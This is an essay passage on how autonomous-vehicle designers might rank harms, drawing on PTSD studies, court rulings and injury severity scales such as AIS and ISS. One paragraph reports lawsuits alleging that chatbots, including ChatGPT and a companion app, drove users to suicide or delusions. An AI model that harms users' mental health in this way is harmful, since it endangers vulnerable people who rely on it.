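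A framework can recognise psychological harm and still leave out lasting illness. In *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles*, Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026) propose a method for finding psychological hazards, arguing that even the newer standards for automated driving cover only physical safety. In their example, a self-driving car turns into a narrow street as a dog pulls its walker out from between parked cars. The walker stops in time, but the car still brakes hard, which startles both the walker and the passenger.

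Sirgabsou and colleagues grade the possible "psychological losses" from S1 to S3, in what they call an early approximation. Stress and surprise are S1, apprehension is S2, and shock and loss of trust in the vehicle are S3. Fear or anxiety is S3 when it comes from a loss of perceived safety and S2 when it comes from unpredictability. The list doesn't include PTSD or any other lasting illness. Their starting point is whether people will accept and use these vehicles, which may explain why loss of trust ranks so high and why long-term illness is missing.

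### How common and lasting trauma is after crashes

People with PTSD relive an event, avoid reminders of it and stay on alert, and their mood and thinking suffer. Shahsavarinia, Sabahi and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the prevalence of post-traumatic stress disorder*, combined 82 studies of people who had been in traffic accidents. Overall, 20.3% had PTSD between one and six months afterwards, with a 95% confidence interval of 18.1% to 22.8%. Where clinicians made the assessment, the rate was lower in the studies that looked later:

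| Time since the accident | PTSD rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 29.4% | 22.4% to 37.5% |
| 3 months | 18.8% | 14.8% to 23.5% |
| 6 months | 13.0% | 9.6% to 17.3% |

Many people apparently recover within months, but the figures for different times come from different studies, so the table doesn't follow one group of patients. Individual results ranged from 2.9% to 77.8%, and Shahsavarinia and colleagues found signs of publication bias, meaning studies with striking results may have been more likely to be published.

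Most of the studies recruited people who had sought medical care, which probably raises the rates. *Predictors of Mental Health Outcomes in Road Traffic Accident Survivors* (Kovacevic, Miskulin and colleagues, 2020) cites a World Health Organization survey of the general population in 13 countries, which found PTSD after only 2.5% of the accidents that people had perceived as life-threatening. Some people would also have had symptoms without a crash. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder (PTSD) Resulting from Road Traffic Accidents (RTA)* reports a small comparison in which 41% of survivors had PTSD, against 13% of a control group.

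The meta-analysis suggests that trauma does not follow only from grave wounds, so a tier based on bodily injury could miss much of it. The clinician-assessed rate was 16.7% among people who attended an emergency department, 18.7% among those admitted to hospital and 20.3% among those with serious injuries, and the confidence intervals overlap heavily. Rates are similar after whiplash, a neck strain that is rarely life-threatening. *Psychiatric Sequelae Following Whiplash Injury* covers one group of 155 patients, of whom 22.3% screened positive for PTSD symptoms at three months, 15.8% at six and 17.1% at twelve. The rate stopped falling after six months, so some of these patients probably had long-term symptoms. A second group, assessed a year after the injury, had a rate of 14.6%, and people with other mild injuries had a rate of 11.1%.

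Evidence on uninjured people is thinner. Kovacevic, Fotez and colleagues (2021), in *Different Patterns of Mental Health Outcomes among Road Traffic Crash Survivors*, followed 200 people in Croatia, some of them uninjured. PTSD symptoms affected 35.5% of the whole group after one month and 20.5% after six. At one month, the uninjured were much less likely to have symptoms than the injured, and people with mild injuries had about 15% of the odds of those with serious or worse injuries. At six months, neither injury nor its severity had a statistically significant association with symptoms.

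That second result is weaker than it sounds. The uninjured group was probably small. For its 2020 paper, the team recruited 155 people through the same emergency service at about the same time, and only 18 of them were uninjured. With a group that small, the study could easily miss a real difference. Chronic pain was also associated with symptoms at six months, so physical injury may still have contributed to them. The study measured symptoms by questionnaire rather than by diagnosis.

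People who were nowhere near the vehicle can also be traumatized. Arnberg, Rydelius and Lundin (2011), in *A longitudinal follow-up of posttraumatic stress*, surveyed pupils after a bus crash on a school trip killed 12 of the 23 children on board. Nine months later, sadness and avoidance were common both in the survivors and in pupils of the same year who had not been in the crash. Grief for classmates isn't the same as PTSD, but a designer who counts psychological injury has to decide which people outside the crash to include.

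All of these people had lived through a crash or lost someone in one. A near miss presumably causes PTSD less often, though it is unclear how much less.

### A near miss against a bruise

Suppose a driverless van loses its brakes on a hill and can take one of two paths. On the first, it passes between a cyclist and a lorry at high speed without touching either, and the cyclist has a 70% chance of developing PTSD that lasts a year. On the second, it scrapes along a kerb until it has almost stopped, then clips a pedestrian with its wing mirror. The mirror breaks, and the pedestrian has a 70% chance of a bruise that lasts two weeks. The two chances are equal to keep probability out of the comparison for now.

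| Where the designer puts lasting trauma | Near miss | Clipped pedestrian | Van's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In no tier | No harm | Harm to a person | Near miss |
| In a tier below bodily injury | Lower-tier harm | Harm to a person | Near miss |
| With bodily injury, in one yes-or-no tier | Harm to a person | Harm to a person, property damage | Near miss |
| In a tier for serious harm, above bruises | Serious harm | Minor harm | Clipped pedestrian |

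Most people would surely prefer a bruise to a year of PTSD, but only the last policy ranks the two harms that way. Moving trauma into the human-harm tier isn't enough if that tier records only whether an option harms somebody, as in Ethan's policy. The two paths then tie, and the van chooses the near miss to avoid damaging its mirror.

The first two policies give the same answer here but differ in other cases. Suppose the van had to choose between a near miss with the cyclist and hitting a garden fence. If its designer had left trauma out, the van would still choose the near miss, because that would count as harmless. If the designer had put trauma in a lower tier that still outranked property, the van would hit the fence. Even with that lower tier, though, it would choose the near miss over bruising someone else.

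The 70% figure is generous to the argument for including trauma. Suppose instead that the bruise is certain and lasts 14 days, that the illness would last 182 days with probability *p*, and that a day of illness is *w* times as bad as a day with a bruise. The near miss is the worse option when

*p* × 182 × *w* > 14.

If *w* is 1, *p* must exceed 7.7%. If a day of PTSD is three times as bad, the threshold drops to about 2.6%. The 13% rate six months after a crash is well above both thresholds, and the 2.5% rate from the general-population survey is just below the lower one. A designer who weighed these harms carefully could therefore reach either answer about a typical near miss, depending on which study seemed more relevant.

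A strict ranking doesn't allow this kind of weighing. If lasting trauma ranks above bruises, even a one-in-a-million chance of PTSD outweighs a certain bruise, and cars often pass close to cyclists. As with the field that might contain a person, designers would have to choose how probable trauma must be before a near miss counts as human harm.

### How courts have drawn the boundary

Judges have repeatedly had to decide whether a mental illness is an injury, sometimes when interpreting the same legal wording. In 1983 all three engines of an Eastern Airlines jet failed on a flight from Miami to the Bahamas. The crew told passengers the plane would have to ditch in the Atlantic, then managed to restart an engine and landed safely. Some of the passengers sued for mental distress. The Warsaw Convention, the treaty that then governed airlines' liability, covered death, wounding and "any other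 bodily injury". In *Eastern Airlines v. Floyd* (1991), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the treaty gave no compensation for purely mental injury. The justices relied on the treaty's original French text, the lack of evidence that its drafters had considered mental injury, and the aim of limiting the liability of a young industry.

The Court of Justice of the European Union read "bodily injury" differently in 2022, in case C-111/21, *Laudamotion*. It was interpreting the Montreal Convention of 1999, which replaced the Warsaw Convention for most purposes. After an engine exploded during take-off from London, the blast from the other engine threw an evacuating passenger several metres through the air, and the passenger was later diagnosed with PTSD. The court reasoned that passengers who suffer equally serious harm in the same accident deserve equal treatment. It ruled that airlines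 must compensate psychological injury on the same terms as bodily injury, even without a connected bodily injury, if the passenger can prove that it affects their general health and won't resolve without medical treatment.

The two treaties have different histories, so the judgments don't strictly contradict each other. But the judges did differ over what the treaty was for and how to treat people whose injuries were equally bad, and neither decision required a new discovery about the mind.

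The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, gave "bodily" different meanings in two cases. In *R v Burstow* (1997), a stalker's silent phone calls and hate mail had left a woman with severe depression, and the court held that a recognisable psychiatric illness could be "grievous bodily harm" under a criminal statute of 1861. In *Morris v KLM* (2002), it held that an airline passenger's clinical depression after an assault by another passenger was not "bodily injury" under the Warsaw Convention. Because the purpose of each text mattered more than the word, a designer who imports a legal definition would have to ask what the definition was for. No judge or legislator wrote these texts to guide a van's choice between two people.

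American law has a rule that closely fits the near miss. In *Consolidated Rail v. Gottshall* (1994), the Supreme Court adopted the "zone of danger" test for railway workers' claims of emotional injury caused by an employer's negligence. Under this test, workers can claim only if they suffered a physical impact or were at immediate risk of one. By analogy, the cyclist would qualify and somebody who watched from a window would not. The test does not consider how ill each person is, though, so it could exclude an onlooker whose PTSD is worse than the cyclist's.

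The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) puts physical and psychological harm in the same category of compensable damage, which is death or personal injury, "including medically recognised damage to psychological health". The directive covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Its recitals limit the psychological harm covered to cases that a doctor has certified, that affect the victim's general health and that could require treatment. A carmaker that read ISO 26262 narrowly could thus be liable for an injury that it never considered in its hazard analysis, at least if the victim could show that the car was defective.

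Several US lawsuits now allege psychological harm from chatbots, which have no physical contact with their users. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the makers of a companion chatbot over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, including claims that the app's design was defective. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. In November 2025, seven more suits accused OpenAI of causing psychological harm through ChatGPT. Four concerned suicides, and in the other three, users alleged that long conversations had drawn them into delusions and breakdowns.

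These are allegations. A death is human harm under any definition, so a suit over a suicide depends mainly on what caused it and who was responsible. The suits over delusions are a clearer test of what counts as human harm, because the alleged injury is purely mental. A chatbot affects people almost entirely through what they read and hear, so a tier for bodily injury would be nearly useless for judging one.

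### Reasons for leaving it out

The Supreme Court was cautious in *Gottshall* because it feared a flood of trivial claims, frauds that juries can't detect, and liability without any predictable limit. Designers have similar worries, some of which are good reasons for caution. But a reason for caution might show that psychological injury matters less than bodily injury, or only that it is harder to measure.

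The most obvious difficulty is prediction. A van can estimate the force of a collision from its speed and the angle of impact, but whether a near miss causes PTSD depends heavily on the person. In the Croatian studies, Kovacevic and colleagues linked symptoms to earlier psychiatric illness, medication use and feeling that one's life was in danger. Cameras can't detect the first two. This makes the label less reliable, but the illness is just as severe, and designers could still use the average rate of PTSD after near misses at a given speed and distance.

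There is also a moral reason not to predict psychological injury too precisely. The team's 2020 paper found that women and people with a psychiatric history were more likely to have PTSD symptoms. A van that used these facts would protect some people by steering towards others. The German ethics commission's rules prohibit distinguishing between potential victims by personal features, including sex and mental constitution. The same objection applies to bodily harm, since old people break bones more easily, but nobody excludes broken bones from the human-harm tier for that reason. Using an average rate for everyone would avoid the objection for both kinds of harm.

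Doctors also wait at least a month before diagnosing PTSD, long after the police have finished their report on the accident. Engineers who learn from those reports will find the physical injuries but not the trauma. However, the delay doesn't indicate how severe an injury is, and ISO/IEC Guide 51 notes that safety can include long-term health consequences.

Recovery is a better argument for leaving out psychological injury because it concerns how much the harm matters. The rate of PTSD at six months is less than half the rate at one month, so much of the early distress seems to pass, and passing distress matters less than lasting illness. This is a reason to count only lasting illness, but not to leave out people who are still ill a year later. The same reasoning would also exclude most bruises.

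In the Croatian data, the odds of PTSD symptoms at both one month and six months were little more than a third as high among people who had not claimed compensation as among those who had. Some claimants may have exaggerated their symptoms, but people who are more ill also have more reason to claim, and a legal dispute can itself prolong distress. The association alone doesn't establish which explanation is right. In the meta-analysis, the rate was 22.8% with self-completed questionnaires and 18.7% with clinicians' assessments, a modest gap with overlapping confidence intervals. Exaggeration on questionnaires is therefore unlikely to account for most of the cases.

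False claims of psychological injury are mainly a problem for courts, which decide after the event and rely partly on the claimant's account. A van's choice comes before anyone has symptoms to describe. False claims could still distort the statistics that the van's designers use, but better statistics would fix that. The *Laudamotion* judges addressed the risk of false claims by requiring medical evidence instead of refusing every claim.

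The hardest objection to dismiss is "concept creep", a term the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced in 2016 for the expansion of psychology's concepts of harm, such as trauma, bullying and abuse, since the late twentieth century. These concepts came to cover new kinds of event as well as milder ones. In 1980 the American diagnostic manual limited PTSD to events outside the range of usual human experience, and later editions included many more events. The expansion can bring neglected suffering to light, so Haslam did not argue that it was simply bad.

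In a strict ranking, extending the definition of harm to milder cases would be dangerous. If a designer copied the losses graded by Sirgabsou and colleagues into the human-harm tier, a car would run over a dog to avoid surprising a passenger. Surprise matters less than a broken leg, which justifies setting a minimum severity for psychological harm. English criminal law already sets one by counting psychiatric illness as bodily harm but excluding ordinary fear, distress and panic. A patient with PTSD is no less ill because other people use the word "trauma" loosely. Bodily injury needs a minimum too, or the car would run over the dog to spare a passenger a scratch.

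None of these reasons supports ranking every bruise above every mental illness, as a separate lower tier for psychological injury does. A designer who wants that ranking could argue that unwanted contact violates a person's body in a way that fear does not. This is a serious moral position, and it would explain why people object to a shove that does no damage. But it concerns the wrong of being touched rather than how badly someone is hurt, so it fits awkwardly in a harm tier. English law doesn't clearly support it either, since common assault (deliberately making someone expect immediate violence) and battery (deliberately striking them) are separate offences with the same maximum sentence.

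## Injury severity scales and the line between minor and serious

A tier that includes both a scratch and a broken neck is too coarse for most emergencies. Designers who want to split it by severity can start with the injury scales that doctors, police forces and safety engineers already use. Copying a scale still involves a value judgment, because people developed each one for a purpose, such as predicting deaths or counting crashes, and a grade that suits that purpose can be a poor guide to whose injury a machine should prevent.

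### From single injuries to whole patients

The Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine first published the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) in 1971. Trained coders grade each injury in a patient's records as 1 (minor), 2 (moderate), 3 (serious), 4 (severe), 5 (critical) or 6 (maximal). In the 1998 edition, a grazed leg is grade 1, a broken collarbone 2, a broken thigh bone 3, and a blood clot more than a centimetre thick on the surface of the brain 5. The grades come from expert consensus (Palmer and Franklyn, 2011, *Assessment of the effects and limitations*), and the association revises them as diagnosis and treatment change.

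Burdett, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Accuracy of “Serious Injury” Reporting*, call AIS a "threat-to-life scale", and *Estimated number of seriously injured road users admitted to hospital in France* describes its grades as levels of immediate severity. So a grade gives little information about how long an injury will hurt or what the patient will be unable to do afterwards. According to a report from the US National Academies, few researchers have tied severity measures to long-term disability, because following patients for years is difficult. *Same Abbreviated Injury Scale Values May Be Associated with Different Risks*, based on the records of one trauma centre, suggests that even the risk of death may differ between patients who have the same grade of injury in different parts of the body.

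The threat to life also depends on the medical care available. Palmer and Franklyn note that many injuries moved to a lower grade because doctors had become better at treating them. For someone injured on a road four hours from the nearest surgeon, the old grade might be more accurate.

AIS grades single injuries, but many crash victims have several. The simplest summary is the patient's worst grade, known as the maximum AIS or MAIS. An international group of road-safety statisticians recommends counting everyone with a MAIS of 3 or more as seriously injured, a definition known as MAIS3+, and the European Commission adopted it in 2013. Because MAIS ignores everything except the worst injury, Baker and colleagues had developed the Injury Severity Score (ISS) in 1974:

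ISS = *a*² + *b*² + *c*²

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the worst grades in the three most badly injured regions of the body. Three grade-5 injuries give the maximum of 75, and a single grade-6 injury scores 75 automatically. Trauma researchers usually treat a score of 16 or more as major trauma.

| Patient's injuries | MAIS | ISS | Serious under MAIS3+? | Major trauma (ISS of 16 or more)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
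| One grade 5 | 5 | 25 | Yes | Yes |
| Three grade 3, in three regions | 3 | 27 | Yes | Yes |
| Three grade 3, all in the chest | 3 | 9 | Yes | No |
| One grade 3, such as a broken thigh bone | 3 | 9 | Yes | No |
| Three grade 2, in three regions | 2 | 12 | No | No |

The patient with three serious injuries in different regions has an ISS of 27, and the patient with one critical injury has an ISS of 25. A machine that had to cause one of these outcomes and minimised ISS would cause the critical injury. If it minimised MAIS, it would cause the three serious ones.

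Squaring AIS grades is odd because they are ranks, like finishing positions in a race, and the step from 3 to 5 may not be as big as squaring makes it. Squaring may still predict deaths well, since several injuries together can kill someone who would have survived any one of them. Hospital data can show which of the two patients is more likely to die, but not which one a machine should spare, unless somebody has already decided that only the chance of dying matters.

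The third row shows how much the score depends on how the body is divided into regions. The New Injury Severity Score, a later variant, uses the three worst injuries wherever they are, which raises that patient's score from 9 to 27.

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, adds another set of lines. Engineers who follow it grade the severity of each hazard from S0 to S3, and Kugler Maag, a consultancy, notes that the standard defines these classes by reference to AIS. An annex gives the following guidance:

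| Class | Description | AIS guidance |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | No injuries | Less than a 10% chance of any injury |
| S1 | Light and moderate injuries | More than a 10% chance of grade 1 or above |
| S2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | More than a 10% chance of grade 3 or above |
| S3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | More than a 10% chance of grade 5 or above |

Each hazard belongs to the highest class whose condition it meets. Engineers draw the lines at grades 3 and 5 and at a probability of 10%. Taken literally, this would put a fault with a 9% chance of killing someone and a 91% chance of hurting nobody in S0, and a fault with an 11% chance of causing a graze in S1. Real crashes don't have such odds, and no sensible engineer would apply the guidance that way, but the example shows that the classes depend on a probability threshold that can't be derived from medicine. The choice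 of scale is also open. Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* quotes the standard as allowing MAIS or ISS instead, although these two scales can rank the same two patients in opposite orders.

### Minor injuries with lasting effects

Whiplash is usually a grade-1 injury because it hardly ever kills anyone. Swedish insurance records are a good source on what happens to people with such injuries, because every Swedish insurer uses the same rules to rate permanent impairment. Doctors rate the loss of function as a percentage, regardless of the person's job or hobbies. Losing the end joint of a thumb is rated at 8%, whiplash at up to 18%, and spinal cord injuries at 20% to 97%.

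Stigson, Gustafsson and colleagues (2015), in *Differences in Long-Term Medical Consequences Depending on Impact Direction Involving Passenger Cars*, studied 36,743 people injured in cars insured by Folksam. They graded all 61,440 injuries on AIS and followed the people for at least three years. Of these injuries, 5,121 led to a permanent impairment of at least 1%. Of those 5,121, 80% were grade-1 injuries, and 64% were grade-1 neck injuries. Grade-1 injuries also accounted for 70% of impairments of at least 10%, which affect daily life through pain, loss of movement or problems with thinking.

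A designer who put grade-1 injuries in a lower tier would therefore demote most of the injuries that left these people permanently impaired. However, these percentages partly reflect how common minor injuries are. The risk from each injury is a better guide to how a machine should treat it:

| Injured region | Injuries that led to any permanent impairment | Injuries that led to impairment of 10% or more |
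|---|---|---|
| Leg or foot | 41.2% | 3.3% |
| Neck | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| Head | 9.6% | 5.6% |
| Chest | 3.2% | 0.2% |

These figures combine all AIS grades and exclude people who died. They also exclude cuts, bruises and burns, which the researchers counted separately wherever they were on the body. Risk also varies widely within the spine. In an earlier Swedish study, Malm and colleagues found that neck injuries were about three times as likely to cause a permanent impairment as upper back injuries.

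Chest injuries can easily kill, but the people who survive them rarely have lasting damage. Leg injuries follow nearly the opposite pattern. So a designer who cared about permanent impairment would rank injuries quite differently from one who cared about death. A designer who replaced AIS with a measure of impairment would still need a cut-off. A neck injury is riskier than a head injury if any impairment counts, but the head injury is more than three times as risky if only impairments of 10% or more count.

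The Swedish figures probably overstate the risk from an ordinary neck strain, because people who recover in a few days may never report one to their insurer. Rating practices can also change. *Impairment and work disability due to whiplash injury following traffic collisions* (1999) examined people with impairments of at least 10%. The share with whiplash rose from 16% in 1989 to 28% in 1994, but the share of work disability due to whiplash did not rise in the same way. People's necks are unlikely to have become more vulnerable in five years, so doctors may have become more willing to recognise the condition, or people more willing to claim for it.

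Newer evidence still suggests that the problem is real. *Long-term whiplash-associated disorders, sickness absence, and disability pension following rear-end car crashes* (Elrud, Friberg and colleagues, 2026) linked Folksam's records of 14,363 people with whiplash to national registers of sick leave and disability pensions. Among them, 12.2% of the women and 8.7% of the men were left with a permanent impairment. In the second year after the crash, about a third of the people with an impairment were off work for more than 90 days, compared with 8.5% of the women and 4.6% of the men without one.

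Some of those people would have been off work anyway, since impairments were more common among people who had taken long sick leave before the crash. Doctors attributed more than 90 days' absence to whiplash itself in only 1.4% of the women and 1.2% of the men. The study uses the same insurer as Stigson and colleagues, so the two studies are not independent.

A French study, *Five years after the accident*, compares 253 adults who had whiplash with 293 who had other AIS grade-1 injuries, such as sprained ankles and shallow wounds. Five years later, the whiplash group reported a poorer physical quality of life. Only about 65% of each group answered the final questionnaire, and people who still had symptoms may have been more likely to reply, but the similar response rates make it less likely that this explains the difference. Because all the injuries had the same grade, a machine using AIS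 could not have told the two groups apart.

Sweden has responded by changing its definition, so that its road-safety target counts people as seriously injured if they have a permanent impairment, whatever their AIS grade. A Swedish driver with lasting neck pain could thus be seriously injured in the national figures but have only a minor injury under MAIS3+, without either classification being mistaken.

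### Police codes and hospital records

Designers who train software to predict injuries need large numbers of crash records, and in the United States most of these come from the police. Officers grade each person on the KABCO scale, which the National Safety Council introduced in 1966. K means killed, O means no injury, and A, B and C are injuries in decreasing order of severity. The officers have little or no medical training and must also direct traffic and interview witnesses.

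Charles Farmer's *Reliability of Police-Reported Information for Determining Crash and Injury Severity* (2003) compares police codes with the AIS grades that specialist investigators gave the same drivers' injuries. Of the drivers whom police had coded A, which then meant "incapacitating", 49% had at most minor injuries. The figure was 53% for women and 44% for men. A system that learned from these codes could come to treat women's minor injuries as serious more often than men's. Few designers would choose that on purpose, and Germany's ethics commission would forbid it.

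Federal officials later tried to make code A clearer by renaming it "suspected serious injury" and listing examples, such as a broken arm or leg, a crush injury, paralysis, or unconsciousness when taken from the scene. Wisconsin adopted the new definition in 2017 after extensive training. Burdett and colleagues linked the state's police reports to hospital data to check the codes against MAIS3+.

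| Worst injury among people coded A | 2009–2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 | 35.2% | 26.2% |
| Grade 2 | 28.8% | 36.3% |
| Grade 3 or above | 36.0% | 37.5% |

The new wording seems to have removed some of the most obvious errors, since fewer people with only minor injuries were coded A. But 62.5% of the people coded A still did not have MAIS3+ injuries, a share hardly lower than before. A later study, *Evaluation of Law Enforcement Agency Injury Severity Assessments*, found that the new definition had no significant effect on overestimation, either immediately or over time.

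Officers also missed serious injuries. In the 2017 data, 1,418 survivors had a MAIS of 3 or more, and police had coded 439 of them (31%) below A. These figures cover only people whose police and hospital records the researchers could link, and in 2017 they could link records for about one crash in six.

Burdett and colleagues count every A below MAIS 3 as an overestimate, but some of the officers who recorded those ratings were following their instructions correctly. A broken fibula, the thinner bone in the lower leg, qualifies for an A because it is a broken leg, but AIS gives it grade 2. Being knocked unconscious for half an hour may also qualify for an A, and the 1998 edition of AIS gave that kind of concussion grade 2. More training would not remove this disagreement, because the two definitions of "serious" include different injuries.

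The problem also appears outside Wisconsin. Brubacher, Chan and Erdelyi, in *Injury severity in police collision reports*, linked driver and hospital records in British Columbia from 2005 to 2015 and found that the injury severity recorded by police correlated poorly with the need for hospital admission. In Michigan, Bowman, Flannagan and colleagues (2024), in *GDPR-anonymous population overlap estimation*, list injury severity among the details that require an officer's subjective judgement.

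### When the grades change

The 2005 edition of AIS and its 2008 update changed the grades of many common injuries. Palmer and Franklyn examined the effect on 32,134 patients in the trauma registry of Victoria, Australia. They used the association's list to convert each 1998 code to its 2008 equivalent, then recalculated every ISS. The number of patients with a score above 15 fell by 28.1%, as 3,649 patients dropped to 15 or below and 44 rose above 15.

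Part of this fall in the number of major trauma patients comes from gaps in the conversion list, which had no equivalent for about a tenth of the injuries. Among patients whose injuries all had an equivalent, the fall was 18.2%, so nearly one in five lost major trauma status because a committee had revised the scale. Nobody re-examined the patients, so these figures are estimates of what direct coding under the new edition would have shown.

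The committee had good reasons. *Impact of Adapting the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS)-2005 from AIS-1998* reports a similar change in patients whose doctors graded them under both editions. The number with critical scores (an ISS above 24) fell from 351 to 266, and the death rate among them rose from 26.2% to 34.2%. The patients who left the critical group were therefore less likely to die than those who stayed, so the new edition better identified the people in most danger.

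Researchers can also move the cut-off to compensate. *The definition of major trauma*, a study of 39,317 patients, found that an ISS of 11 or more under the 2008 edition, or 12 or more under the 2015 edition, corresponds to the traditional 16. In each case, about 13% of the patients who met the cut-off died in hospital and about 47% needed intensive care. The study convincingly identifies which new cut-offs match the old one, but it doesn't explain why major trauma should be defined as a group in which 13% of patients die, rather than 5% or 25%. Palmer and Franklyn, who use the traditional cut-off, call major trauma an important but "often arbitrary" way to separate patients, and trace the threshold to survival expectations from 1987.

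Some AIS grades are separated by small physical differences. The 1998 edition assigned grade 4 to a blood clot up to a centimetre thick on one side of the brain's surface. The 2008 edition assigns these clots grade 3 if they are thinner than 6 millimetres and grade 4 if they are thicker. A radiologist can measure this difference on a scan, but no car's software could predict it before a crash.

Changing who judges severity can shift a condition's rating more than revising a medical manual can. The Global Burden of Disease project, which estimates how much healthy life people lose to each illness and injury, gives every condition a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death). In the 1990s, panels of health professionals set the weights. For the 2010 edition, researchers surveyed about 30,000 people, in five countries and through a website, asking which of two described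 people was healthier. The weight for blindness fell from about 0.6 to about 0.2.

The questions changed along with the judges. The professionals had compared the value of helping different groups of patients, so the fall doesn't prove that the public considers blindness less severe than doctors do. It does show how much a weight depends on whom researchers ask and how they phrase the question. A designer who had put every condition with a weight above 0.5 in the top tier would have had to remove blindness, although the condition itself hadn't changed.

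### How many minor injuries equal one death?

American transport officials have to compare injuries with deaths whenever they decide whether a safety measure is worth its cost. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives a current value of $14.2 million for preventing one statistical death. Officials value an injury as a fraction of that amount, according to the victim's worst AIS grade. The fractions below come from the truck and bus regulator's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025). The last two columns are calculated from these figures.

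| Worst grade | Fraction of a life | Value | Number equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003 | $42,600 | 333 |
| 2 | 0.047 | $667,400 | 21 |
| 3 | 0.105 | $1,491,000 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 0.266 | $3,777,200 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 0.593 | $8,420,600 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 1 | $14,200,000 | 1 |

These values cover only the loss of life and health. FMCSA adds medical bills, lost earnings and legal costs separately. The fractions are averages, so a neck strain that heals in a week and one that hurts for decades both count as 0.003. The US Department of Transportation (2011) published the same fractions, based on a study of how much healthy life people lose to injuries. The dollar value assigned to a life has risen since then, but a minor injury still counts as the same fraction of a death.

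On these figures, 334 minor injuries are slightly worse than one death. Under a strict ranking that puts death first, no number of minor injuries outweighs one death. A machine that followed this ranking would bruise a million people to save one life, and many people would think that right. Each of the million would suffer only a bruise that heals, while the one person would otherwise die. This is a serious reason to reject the official exchange rate when two harms differ so much in severity.

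It is much harder to defend the same priority between neighbouring grades. The following steps use the US fractions, rounding up to whole people:

1. Two grade-5 injuries are worse than one death (1.186 against 1).
2. Three grade-4 injuries are worse than one grade-5 injury (0.798 against 0.593).
3. Three grade-3 injuries are worse than one grade-4 injury (0.315 against 0.266).
4. Three grade-2 injuries are worse than one grade-3 injury (0.141 against 0.105).
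5. Sixteen grade-1 injuries are worse than one grade-2 injury (0.048 against 0.047).

Multiplying the numbers gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 16 = 864. Anyone who accepts all five steps and thinks "worse than" carries over from one step to the next must accept that 864 minor injuries are worse than one death. Philosophers call this a spectrum argument. The exact numbers don't matter, because any finite number at each step leads to the same kind of conclusion.

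Someone who thinks that no number of bruises outweighs a death can deny that "worse than" is transitive, meaning that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C. A few philosophers do deny this, but a machine that compares options tier by tier relies on it. Otherwise, they must reject one of the steps by naming two neighbouring grades and holding that no number of injuries at the lower grade is as bad as one at the higher grade. Every cut-off in a strict ranking implies a claim of this kind.

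MAIS3+ puts the cut-off between grades 2 and 3. By the US figures, an average grade-3 injury is about 2.2 times as bad as an average grade-2 injury, a ratio no larger than that between grades 5 and 4. The largest relative jump, nearly sixteenfold, is between grades 1 and 2. A designer who trusted these figures and wanted a single line would have more reason to draw it there, although a broken collarbone would then outrank any number of grade-1 neck injuries, including those that never heal.

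### One grade, two opposite choices

Suppose a driverless bus can either brake so hard that 20 standing passengers fall and break their collarbones, or swerve and knock down a cyclist, who breaks the radius, a forearm bone. The cyclist's fracture is displaced, meaning the broken ends have moved out of line, and the 1998 edition of AIS puts it at grade 3. The conversion list that Palmer and Franklyn used gives it a lower grade in the newer edition, and this example assumes that grade is 2. A broken collarbone is grade 2 in both editions. The bus's designer puts grade 3 and above in a tier for serious injury, which outranks the tier for minor injury.

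| | Harm from braking | Harm from swerving | Strict ranking | Sum of the US fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 grades | 20 minor injuries | 1 serious injury | Brake | Swerve (0.94 against 0.105) |
| 2008 grades | 20 minor injuries | 1 minor injury | Swerve | Swerve (0.94 against 0.047) |

With the old grades, the bus breaks 20 collarbones to spare one forearm. With the new ones, all the injuries are in the same tier, so the bus compares their numbers and hits the cyclist. The crash, the injuries and the order of the tiers are the same in both rows. In the weighted sum, the new grade reduces the harm from swerving by 0.058, far too little to affect the choice. In the strict ranking, it removes the only injury from the tier that had decided the choice.

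As with the truck and the substation, a new label can reverse a choice based on weighted sums only when the totals are close, so a mistake does little damage. With two passengers instead of 20, the harm from braking would be 0.094, which is between 0.047 and 0.105, so the revision would reverse the weighted choice too. Under the strict ranking, the revision would reverse the choice whether there were 20 passengers or 20,000.

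Using more tiers doesn't solve this. A designer could give each of the six grades its own tier, which would distinguish a critical injury from a serious one. But this would create five cut-offs instead of one, and at each of them a single injury would outweigh any number of injuries in the grade below. Any change in an injury's grade could then reverse a choice, whereas with one cut-off only changes across that line matter. Using fewer tiers avoids the problem but treats very different injuries alike.

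### What the scales are good for

The doctors and statisticians who use these scales could fairly reply that they never meant them for a machine of this kind. The scales work reasonably well for their own purposes. The *Trauma Data Linkage Initiative Report* (2025), from California's emergency medical authority (EMSA), found that patients in higher ISS categories were more likely to need intensive care and a ventilator. The National Academies report describes MAIS3+ as a good predictor of death in hospital. Even the police codes are useful. In Wisconsin in 2017, the average MAIS was 2.20 for people coded A and 1.26 for those coded B, so officers could usually tell the worse injuries from the milder ones.

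These uses also tolerate a lot of error. In triage, paramedics decide who needs a specialist trauma centre, and they can send patients there as a precaution when unsure. Lossius et al. (2012) cite the American College of Surgeons' view that missing 5% to 10% of the gravely injured is unavoidable, and note that most systems have an overtriage rate of 30% to 50%, meaning that many patients sent to specialist care turn out not to need it. Overtriage costs money and takes up beds, but a doctor soon sees the patient and can correct the mistake.

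Errors in individual injury codes can cancel out in the totals, or at least stay steady. Each year from 2009 to 2017, between 59% and 68% of Wisconsin's A codes were overestimates by the medical standard. If the number of A codes had still fallen by half over that period, the roads would very probably have become safer. Hospitals can compare their results in the same way. Eidenbenz et al. (2025) explain that severity scores let hospitals account for how badly hurt their patients were to begin with.

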